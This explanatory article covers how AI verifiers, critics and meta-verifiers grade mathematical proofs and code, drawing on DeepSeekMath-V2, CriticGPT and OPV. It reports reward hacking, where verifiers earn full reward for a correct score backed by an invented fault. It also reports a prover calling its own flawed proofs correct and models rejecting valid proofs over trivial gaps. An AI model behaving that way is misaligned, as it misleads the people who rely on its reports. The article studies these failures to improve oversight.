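# Meta-verifiers and human-trained critics for mathematical proofs: what they add to a single verifier and what they cost

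## Why proofs are hard to grade automatically

A meta-verifier is a language model that checks another language model's review of a mathematical proof. The reviewing model, called the verifier, reads a problem and a proposed proof, lists the faults it finds and gives the proof a score. The meta-verifier judges whether those faults exist and whether they justify the score. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a pair on grades from mathematicians, then used the verifier's scores to train a model that writes proofs.

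These proofs are mostly written in natural language, the mix of prose and symbols that mathematicians publish. A program can check every step of a proof if someone first writes the theorem and its proof as code in Lean, a language made for this purpose. Otherwise, the only way to find out whether a proof is right is to read it.

### Scoring by the final answer

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to make a language model better at mathematics. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, described it to Scientific American in much the same way, as rewarding good behavior and penalizing bad. In symbols, training pushes up the expected score

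$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)]$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an attempt that the model $\pi$ writes, and $R$ is the score. Everything the procedure has to go on is in $R$. If $R$ gives high marks to some kind of bad attempt, the model will learn to write that kind of attempt too.

In mathematics, the standard $R$ has been a check of the final answer. A contest such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination asks for a whole number, and a program can compare the model's number with the right one using very little compute. Shao and colleagues credit training with this check with raising language models from poor to near-perfect scores on such contests within a year. They also name two limits of this approach.

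Rewarding only the final answer has two limits. First, a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. A final-answer reward gives that attempt full marks and makes crossing out digits more likely next time. Second, many problems have no answer to compare. "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" already states its conclusion, so only the argument can be graded.

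The gap between answers and arguments was plain in July 2025, when the evaluation project MathArena tested several leading models on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a school contest that requires full written proofs. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 out of 42, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. The Decoder reported that the attempts were full of logical errors, incomplete arguments and made-up theorems. Those models are now out of date. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recounts that an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 on the same problems that month. But former Olympiad medalists had to read the proofs to determine that score.

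### Provers, verifiers and two kinds of error

The obvious fix is to replace the answer check with a model that reads the proof. A prover is a model that writes proofs (Shao and colleagues call it a "proof generator"). A critique is a written review of a proof (a "proof analysis" in their paper), and a critic is any model trained to write critiques. A verifier is a critic that must also score the proof. In DeepSeek's scheme, it gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a critical gap.

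Shao and colleagues found that, without training as verifiers, models that learned mathematics from final-answer rewards often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. Training on expert scores helps, but a verifier rewarded only for giving the right score can still write critiques that hallucinate errors in the proof. Meta-verifiers are meant to address this problem.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman borrows an account of proof from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes. She treats deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who resists until the argument compels belief. In automatic grading, the verifier fills the skeptic's role. A verifier that rejects every proof is no more useful than one that accepts every proof, so measuring a verifier takes at least two numbers,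 such as how often it rejects correct proofs and how often it accepts flawed ones.

A false accept passes an invalid proof, and a false reject turns down a valid one. (Where papers treat "valid" as the positive class, a false accept is a "false positive".) The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of valid proofs that the verifier accepts. The true negative rate, TNR, is the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean,

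$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}},$$

which is low if either rate is low.

A useless verifier can still have high plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Suppose there are 100 proofs, 20 valid and 80 invalid. That is close to the mix in Hard2Verify, a test set which has 37 valid and 163 invalid solutions, according to Liu. Three hypothetical verifiers might grade the 100 proofs as follows.

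| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (of 20) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 80) | Accuracy | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Harsh | 4 | 78 | 82% | 20% | 97.5% | 33% |
| Moderate | 18 | 56 | 74% | 90% | 70% | 79% |

The harsh verifier has the highest accuracy but rejects sixteen of the twenty valid proofs. The moderate verifier has the lowest accuracy, below even that of rejecting every proof, but its balanced F1 is much higher.

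Balanced F1 leaves something out as well. The moderate verifier accepts 42 proofs, and 24 of them are invalid. As a reward for a prover it would reinforce more bad proofs than good ones. If a share $p$ of the prover's attempts are valid, the invalid share of what a verifier accepts is

$$\frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}.$$

For the moderate verifier, the share of accepted proofs that are invalid is 57% when $p$ is 20% and would be 25% if $p$ were 50%. So even if a verifier's TPR and TNR never change, it gives a worse training signal as the problems get harder and the prover is right less often. The harsh verifier accepts only six proofs, two of them invalid, so its signal is cleaner but gives the prover very little to learn from.

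Liu therefore prefers to make TNR as high as possible while keeping the share of valid proofs rejected under a small fixed limit. With a limit of 5%, the moderate verifier fails because it rejects two valid proofs in twenty. Liu reports that on two of three test sets, one of Putnam competition problems and one of research problems, the open model gpt-oss-120b, judging alone, could meet the 5% limit only by accepting every proof. The experiment deliberately used a weak model to imitate problems beyond a verifier's reliable ability, so the result shows how a verifier can fail on problems too hard for it, but doesn't measure the best verifiers of 2026.

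### 722 papers in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, claiming results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that each result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute on average, which they estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000.

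The next day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two dependent papers used. None of the three came with Lean code. Around 45% of the 722 papers had Lean code, according to Xena's 12 November blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. The distinction between having some code and having a complete certificate matters because some of the code covers only part of its paper. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the main result.

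Xena's count of withdrawn proofs was still three in mid-November. Fourteen other proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, and Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. OpenAI had warned in its release notes that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

Three in 722 is a small fraction, but it includes only errors that somebody found. Finding them is slow because some of the manuscripts run to 170 or 200 pages (Xie, 2026, *What the Machine Invented*) and several depend on other unverified papers in the same release. None had been through peer review, and OpenAI's own catalogue of the Lean work listed the review status as "unchecked". Friedman complains in *Proofs and Prompts* that the problems nonetheless counted as "solved" on the day of release, before mathematicians could examine the proofs.

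*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a review of eleven of the papers, all OpenAI preprints that each claim to solve a central problem in their area. The review used OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes errors and a second checks whether they are real. Liu, who works on the system, reports a nontrivial mistake in all eleven. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, and the main conclusions survived revision. Eleven papers with prominent claims are not a random sample, so we can infer little from them about the error rate in the other 711. But a count of withdrawals clearly understates how many proofs were wrong as written.

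The eleven also make a TNR hard to compute, because a verifier's error rates always depend on what someone decides to count as valid. All eleven were invalid proofs by a strict standard, but fine for a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true. DeepSeek's scale has a 0.5 for cases in between, but two careful graders could still disagree about where a given paper belongs.

Serious errors can also look minor on the page. A single wrong sign, for example, invalidated three papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, notes that an important error and a harmless typo can each involve only a couple of symbols, and that models tend to confuse the two.

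The supervision gap is the distance between what a model can produce and what its supervisors can reliably judge. OpenAI ran into it on a small scale in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians took from their current research. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. By Liu's account, about five of its ten solutions held up after that review. A group of experts can manage to read ten proofs but not seven hundred, and a training run needs scores for many more than that.

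### Where a verifier's own training comes from

A verifier that is to stand in for the experts has to learn from something, and there are three places to get the lesson.

Human grades are the closest thing to ground truth for a natural-language proof. At DeepSeek, mathematicians scored a random sample of proofs that a model had written for contest problems, and later scored critiques of proofs. This grading is slow, and Shao and colleagues found that it took longer as the problems got harder and the errors subtler. The supervision gap applies in full to human grades, because a grader who cannot follow a proof cannot label it.

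A developer can have a model review each proof many times and use the combined verdict as a label, which takes compute but no mathematician. However, a model may miss the same errors when reviewing a proof that it missed when writing it. DeepSeek saw something like this when it asked its prover to write a proof and assess it in one go. The prover tended to call its proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found the flaws.

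The third source is an outside checker or a stronger model. Lean is the strictest such checker, but it only works on proofs that someone has written as code. A stronger model can grade natural-language proofs directly, but its grades are only as reliable as its TPR and TNR on proofs of that difficulty. Using a stronger model may not be enough. Liu and two co-authors tested an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-6 Astra found no errors. OSVerify, running the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that affected three places in the draft. This is a single case, reported by people who help build OSVerify, but it suggests that how a system organizes its checking can matter as much as the model it uses.

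Developers can also change the source of labels during training. DeepSeek started with human grades, and in the last two rounds of training it took all its labels from the models' own judgments.

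## Training a critic on human ratings of its critiques

OpenAI trained critics for summaries and computer code before DeepSeek trained its verifier for proofs. In both OpenAI projects, people still graded the answers, and the critic helped them by pointing out faults they might otherwise miss.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with short summaries of stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. They fine-tuned language models to imitate critiques of summaries written by human labelers. The same models also learned from human yes-or-no labels to judge whether a critique was valid and helpful, which is close to what a meta-verifier does.

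Labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. When someone had written a summary to mislead, labelers who saw critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the team found no clear sign that this skill was catching up with the models' ability to tell good answers from bad ones. The team concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques.

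Imitation has another drawback. It trains a model to write what a labeler would have written, even if a better critique was possible.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic on human ratings of its critiques instead of by imitation. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4-family model that reads a programming question and an answer, quotes suspicious parts of the answer and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", which it enforced by checking whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check.

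The training used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind ChatGPT itself. People rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model trains to get high predicted ratings. For CriticGPT there were five steps:

1. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written so that it contained a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They had a critic model to test against, and their instructions were to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three tries.
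2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained nitpicks or made-up problems, how concise it was and how good it was overall.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings.
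4. The critic trained against the reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. When the trained critic reviewed new code, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and picked one.

The reward used only the overall rating, so a critique with one hallucinated fault could still score higher than an accurate one if it also caught a serious bug that the other missed. Contractors had instructions to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques, but each had to decide how much a false claim should count against a critique.

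### Why plant bugs?

Planting a bug in the code tells the contractor at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Without a planted bug, the contractor has to rate critiques of code that may or may not be wrong. They may be unable to check an obscure claim, and if a critique misses a serious bug, they may have missed it too. Style can also sway the rating, and many answers have no serious bug, so the critic learns little from them.

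McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more on whether a critique caught the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was an ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answer. They agreed significantly more when the code contained a planted bug and came with a description of it.

The team also trained critics using only ratings of critiques of unmodified code. In automated tests with GPT-4 as the judge, these critics did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. The team suspects that the inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

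### Trading coverage against false claims

A critique that lists more faults is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. The search in step 5 lets a developer choose a balance between the two without retraining the critic.

The search forces the critic to start by quoting part of the answer and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and samples four continuations of each, then repeats this twice more. That makes $4 + 3 \times 2 \times 4 = 28$ candidates. The search then picks the critique $c$ with the highest value of

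$$r(c) + \lambda\, h(c)$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score, $h(c)$ is the number of quoted passages and $\lambda$ is a bonus for length. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 2.0, and another has five comments and a score of 1.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the shorter critique wins, 2.2 to 1.9. With $\lambda = 0.3$ the longer one wins, 2.9 to 2.6.

Because the search always forces a quotation, it never returns a critique that accepts the answer as correct, so CriticGPT with search is not a verifier. The team separately trained classifiers to detect whether code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues had worried about the opposite case, in which models could recognize flaws without describing them.

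McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training a model, because testing each setting properly would have required a separate and expensive training run. A later OpenAI team had a practical answer for code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for deployment. For the code reviewer that they did deploy, they put precision (the share of reported faults that are real) ahead of coverage, because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. In their account, a reported fault is worth showing to a programmer when

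$$P(\text{correct}) \cdot C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \cdot C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

is positive, where each $C$ is a cost. They accept more false alarms from a checker that only supplies rewards during training, and recommend building the two separately. For a prover there must be some limit to this, or the verifier becomes as unhelpful as the harsh one in the earlier example.

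### What the ratings bought

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on planted bugs held out from training and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier rater had caught. Raters did not know who or what had written each critique, and nobody rated their own critiques.

| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
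| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval extends only about one standard error either side of the estimate, but all three results would still be clearly above 50% with intervals twice as wide. The first and third rows are easy to mix up because the paper's abstract reports 63% for the comparison with contractors, and OpenAI's summary, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports 63% for the comparison with ChatGPT.

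On planted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. This preference partly reflects style and conciseness, but both CriticGPT and ChatGPT without the special training also caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

The contractors reported a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code, and spent around fifty minutes on a typical review. Even so, they wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the programming library. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely beat the models. The study compares the models with the people OpenAI was paying to check code, which is the relevant comparison for a company deciding how to collect labels.

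The team also estimated that matching the gain from the special training through pre-training alone, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, would take about 30 times more pre-training compute. The estimate is for GPT-4-era models and may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

In another test, the critic reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. But the result suggests that the critic was useful for deciding which answers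 to recheck, even on kinds of tasks it had not been trained on.

The experiments with human-machine teams are the closest to meta-verification, because contractors reviewed critiques that CriticGPT had written and could edit them. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's and had fewer nitpicks and hallucinated faults, though still more than those contractors wrote alone. OpenAI also reports that trainers sometimes made labeling errors after seeing a problem the critic had hallucinated.

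### Would this work for proofs?

The planted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to spot. The mix of error types also differed, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many types that were rare among the planted bugs. Before the search was added, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive on natural bugs than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to caution, since CriticGPT made fewer false claims, and partly to the greater compute used to train ChatGPT.

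The mismatch between planted and natural errors could be worse for proofs. Someone who changes a sign in the middle of a correct proof will often leave the next line inconsistent with it, and a critic can learn to look for the inconsistency. A prover that makes the same mistake may carry the wrong sign through to the end, so the proof reads smoothly and the critic has to check the mathematics. A developer who plants an error would need to rewrite the rest of the proof to match, or test the critic on natural errors as well.

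The code was also short, and the critique format suits faults that the critic can quote. McAleese and colleagues did not study complex bugs spread across many lines. In a proof, the fault may be a missing case or a term whose meaning changes between page 3 and page 20.

An experiment in the paper's appendix is a better guide to hard proofs than the main results. The team took difficult competition programming problems and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search, did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect a mismatch in compute, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to each problem but asked the critic for only one critique. A prover that makes many attempts at a hard theorem would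 create the same mismatch unless the verifier also gets more compute.

McAleese and colleagues also never tested whether a model trained with the critic's help wrote better code. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better labels, and better labels to a better model, but they acknowledge that this could fail if critics introduce consistent biases of their own.

### Human labels for mathematical reasoning

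In mathematics, most of the early human data covered solutions rather than critiques. Labelers marked which steps were wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset with about 800,000 labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions. It was built to train a process reward model, which scores each step instead of only the final answer. To work on the project, labelers had to agree with reference labels at least 75% of the time.

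About 95% of PRM800K came from a second phase in which solutions were selected for labeling. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), the current reward model ranked several solutions to each problem, and labelers saw the incorrect ones it ranked highest. This focused human effort on the reward model's mistakes. It also gave the labels some of the advantage of planted bugs, because a wrong final answer guarantees an error somewhere in the solution, although a proof has no final answer to provide that guarantee.

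The common automatic substitute has the same limitation. A model continues a partial solution $N$ times, and the last step gets the score

$$\frac{\text{number of continuations that reach the known answer}}{N}.$$

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for such models, and notes that automatic labels can be worse than human ones. Some step scorers are now trained without labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports one that is competitive with several trained on human labels at picking the best of eight solutions.

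*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) came closer to grading proofs. Its problems range from school to undergraduate level and include proofs as well as calculations. One model first condenses the solver's long working into numbered steps, which are easier for both people and the verifier to check. OPV, a verifier with 32 billion parameters, then identifies the first wrong step or accepts the whole solution, and gives a short explanation.

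Experts on the Shanghai AI Laboratory's project annotated more than 40,000 solutions over several rounds. In each round, the current verifier judged every solution several times. About 80% of the annotation budget went to the solutions where its verdicts varied most, and the rest went to solutions where they were consistent, to catch mistakes the verifier repeated. Three experts then independently looked for the first wrong step, using a reference solution. The team kept a label only if all three found the solution correct, or if at least two located an error within two steps of each other. Experts did not count a flaw as an error if two or three sentences could fix it.

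For reinforcement learning, if the true first error is at step $\ell$ and the verifier names step $\hat{\ell}$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the verifier wrongly accepts or rejects the solution,} \\ \gamma^{|\hat{\ell} - \ell|} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.5, finding the exact step would earn 1 and being two steps off would earn 0.25.

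On a held-out test of about 2,200 solutions, roughly half of them correct, OPV judged correctness accurately 83.1% of the time without a reference solution. The model it started from scored 69.4%, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 75.6%. The first stage of training barely helped, raising accuracy to 69.8%, and the second raised it to 77.6%. The final model was trained on more annotations and also with reinforcement learning, so the last increase is not due to human labels alone. On ProcessBench, an older test with easier errors, OPV did no better than the best larger models.

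The held-out test used the same annotation rules as the training data, which may have helped OPV. Both excluded solutions the experts could not agree on, which might be a large share of research-level proofs. A separate check gives better evidence of how often OPV hallucinates faults. Wu and colleagues ran OPV on 674,000 mathematical solutions from a public dataset that had been filtered only by final answer. OPV flagged 53,700 of them, and people reviewed 50 of those. Six of the 50 solutions were correct, including two that OPV had flagged because a poor summary left out part of the argument. The false alarm rate among the reviewed flags was therefore 12%, but with such a small sample the true rate could easily be twice that.

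OPV's reward depends only on the step number, so the verifier gets the full reward even if it identifies the right step but invents a reason. The experts wrote explanations, but training did not compare the verifier's explanations with them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to use human critiques in training models that judge general answers, not specifically proofs. It rewards the judge for a correct verdict and also for a critique whose main points match those of a human critique. Because human critiques are expensive, a second model, MetaRM, learns from a limited number of them to predict the critique reward, and supplies it for examples where people have labeled only the verdict. However, a critic gets no credit for finding a real fault that the human missed, and on a difficult proof that may be the fault that matters.

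## Training a verifier and then a meta-verifier on expert grades

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek first trained a verifier using only expert scores for proofs. Mathematicians then graded the verifier's critiques instead of writing critiques for it to match, so a real fault could count even if nobody had noticed it before.

### Expert scores for proofs

The team collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, giving priority to olympiads, to the tests countries use to pick their olympiad teams, and to problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof.

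A variant of DeepSeek's general reasoning model then wrote the proofs. It had no special training for theorem proving and tended to write short proofs with mistakes, so the team had it revise each proof over several rounds. Mathematicians gave scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 to a random sample of proofs spread across subjects such as algebra and number theory. Shao and colleagues do not report how many proofs the mathematicians scored or how often two of them would have agreed on a score.

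Each item in this data set has a problem, a proof and a single score. The experts on the OPV project also located the first wrong step and explained it. A single score is quicker to collect, but a verifier trained on it has to infer why a proof lost marks.

The numbers also depend on DeepSeek's grading conventions. Under its rubric, a proof that relies on a result from a paper cannot score 1 unless it proves that result too. This rule is sensible for contest problems, where the cited result may amount to the problem itself, but it would be strange for research, where nearly every new proof relies on published ones. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system whose meta-verification prompt repeats DeepSeek's rule. When choosing which proofs to submit to the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, however, the team allowed a proof to cite an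 established theorem by name, provided that the theorem applied and did not contain the main difficulty of the problem.

### The first reward

DeepSeek trained the verifier from a model it had already fine-tuned on reasoning about mathematics and code. The verifier's input is the problem, the proof and the scoring rubric, without a reference solution. Its critique must cover the key steps and any step that initially seemed doubtful. If a doubtful step turns out to be correct, the critique explains why it seemed doubtful and why it holds. If a step is wrong, the critique explains the error and how seriously it affects the proof.

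The reward for a critique is

$$R_{\text{format}} \times \left(1 - |s' - s|\right)$$

where $s$ is the expert's score for the proof and $s'$ is the verifier's. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response contains a fixed opening phrase and a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise. This is a check on layout, and a critique with nothing between the two phrases would seem to pass it.

The second factor is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a score that is half a point off, and 0 for confusing a perfect proof with a worthless one. This makes 0.5 a safe choice when the verifier is uncertain. Suppose it assigns a 40% chance to a correct score of 0, 20% to 0.5 and 40% to 1. Answering 0 or 1 would give an average of 0.5, while answering 0.5 would give 0.6. The verifier therefore does best with the middle score, even though that score has only a 20% chance of being correct, and its critique has to report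 a minor error to match.

DeepSeek trained the verifier with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on the company's general-purpose model, defines the advantage of response $i$ as

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A critique therefore benefits only by earning more than other critiques of the same proof, and training has no reason to prefer one of two critiques with equal rewards.

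Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. According to the same report, mathematics training can work better with a weak penalty or none. If DeepSeek trained its verifier that way, very little besides the reward would have kept it from writing false critiques.

### The right score for the wrong reason

Take the problem "Prove that if $n^2$ is even, then $n$ is even", and this attempt at a proof:

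> Let $n = 2k$. Then $n^2 = 4k^2$, which is even.

Every statement in the proof is true, but an expert would give it 0 because it proves the converse. It starts by assuming that $n$ is even, which is what it was supposed to show.

Suppose one critique points out that the proof runs in the wrong direction and gives it 0. Another also gives it 0, but because it wrongly claims that the algebra should have $2k^2$ in place of $(2k)^2$. Both critiques earn the full reward of 1 because the training data contains only the expert's score, which both match.

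Shao and colleagues identified this loophole. It applies to flawed proofs, because reporting an invented fault in a valid proof would normally lower the score the verifier gives and so reduce its reward. The model that wrote DeepSeek's proofs was error-prone, so flawed proofs were probably common in the training data.

The first reward doesn't favor invented faults over real ones. But a verifier that gives a low score has to report a fault, and on a hard proof it is easier to make up a plausible fault than to find the real one.

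Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured how often models reject a bad proof without giving the right reason. Experts marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. The team scored eleven model configurations on the verdict alone, then on the verdict and explanation together, requiring the explanation to agree with the expert's. The average TNR was 12.3 points lower on the second measure. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections lacked an adequate explanation. TPR hardly changed, since accepting a valid proof doesn't require the model to explain an error.

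Some of those inadequate explanations reported real faults, since a critique can correctly describe a minor slip and still miss the error that invalidates the proof. The grader in this test, gpt-oss-120b, also treated a reported fault as false if the experts had not marked that step, unless the step came after the first fatal error. The grader agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, so grading mistakes probably explain only a small part of the drop. The test shows that a correct verdict is weak evidence of a correct critique, even with strong models. It can't show how much worse score-only training makes the problem, because none of the models was DeepSeek's first verifier.

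### Grading the critiques

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the first verifier's critiques of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 under a second rubric. They then trained a new model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades from the problem, the proof and the critique. It lists any faults in the critique before grading it. Its reward has the same form as the verifier's, with one factor for format and another for closeness to the expert's grade.

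The meta-verifier can therefore also earn full reward by giving a critique the right grade for a bad reason, since no third layer checks its explanations. This matters less than it did for the verifier, because the verifier's reward uses only the meta-verifier's grade. But a meta-verifier that learned to grade on superficial features, such as how specific a critique sounds, might do well on familiar proofs and badly on new ones.

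The second rubric has four parts:

- Restatement: whether the proof really does what the critique describes it as doing.
- Faults: whether each reported fault exists, and whether the critique explains it accurately.
- Expression: whether the critique contains miscalculations, typos or careless claims.
- Score: whether the critique's score fits the faults it reports.

The second part matters most. A critique gets 0 if all the faults it reports are false and 0.5 if only some are, whatever the proportion. If it reports no false faults, the meta-verifier checks its expression and its score, then gives it 0.5 if either has a problem and 1 otherwise.

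Under the rules on expression, a critique that shows one step is wrong may add that later conclusions lack a rigorous demonstration, but it may not call those conclusions wrong. In the proof about even squares, the argument fails but the theorem is true, so a critique that found the real flaw and added "therefore the claim is false" would get only 0.5.

A fault can also be real but minor. Kong and colleagues examined 95 cases in which GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected a valid proof, and attributed 94 to excessive strictness. The model often treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a substantive error. DeepSeek's second rubric addresses this only indirectly. A critique that reports a trivial gap and gives the proof 0 should lose half its grade because the score doesn't fit the fault. If it gives 0.5 instead, the meta-verifier may well give the critique full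 marks, and the critique then loses reward only if the expert gave the proof 1.

With the meta-verifier trained, the reward for the verifier became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{score}}$ is the earlier $1 - |s' - s|$ and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade for the critique. Shao and colleagues trained the verifier again with this reward. They also trained it on the graded critiques, using the meta-verifier's own reward, so a single model ended up able to do both jobs. By the meta-verifier's grades, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in how accurately the verifier scored proofs.

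Using one model for both jobs makes the system easier to run but the two layers less independent. If the model gets a definition wrong, it may report a false error when reviewing a proof and then confirm that error when reviewing the critique.

Moshkov and colleagues reused almost the same second rubric to make training data for NVIDIA's model. Of their 414,890 fine-tuning examples, 52,016 (about one in eight) were reviews of critiques, compared with 236,360 reviews of proofs. They trained the model to meta-verify as well as to write, check and revise proofs, but their system did no meta-verification during the olympiad itself.

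### What each critique earns

The flawed proof about even squares shows how the two rewards differ. Its real flaw is that it proves the converse, and the false fault is the claim about $(2k)^2$. The expert's score is 0, and every critique in the table has the correct format.

| Critique | Verifier's score | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | First reward | Reward with meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
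| Reports only the false fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports only the real flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports both | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports nothing and accepts the proof | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports nothing but scores the proof 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports the real flaw but treats it as minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Suppose the first four critiques form one GRPO group. Under the first reward, they earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. The critique that reports only a false fault and the one that reports only the real flaw both have an advantage of +0.25, so training makes both more likely. With the meta-verifier, the rewards are 0, 1, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.375. The advantage falls to −0.375 for the critique with only the false fault and rises to +0.625 for the one with only the real flaw. The critique that reports both still has a small positive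 advantage, +0.125, because two of the other three critiques earn 0. Its advantage would be negative in a group where most critiques reported only the real flaw.

DeepSeek multiplied $R_{\text{score}}$ and $R_{\text{meta}}$, so a zero in either factor makes the whole reward zero. If it had averaged them, the critique with only a false fault would still have earned 0.5 for its correct score. The critique that accepted the proof would also have earned 0.5, because the meta-verifier gives full marks to a critique that reports no faults.

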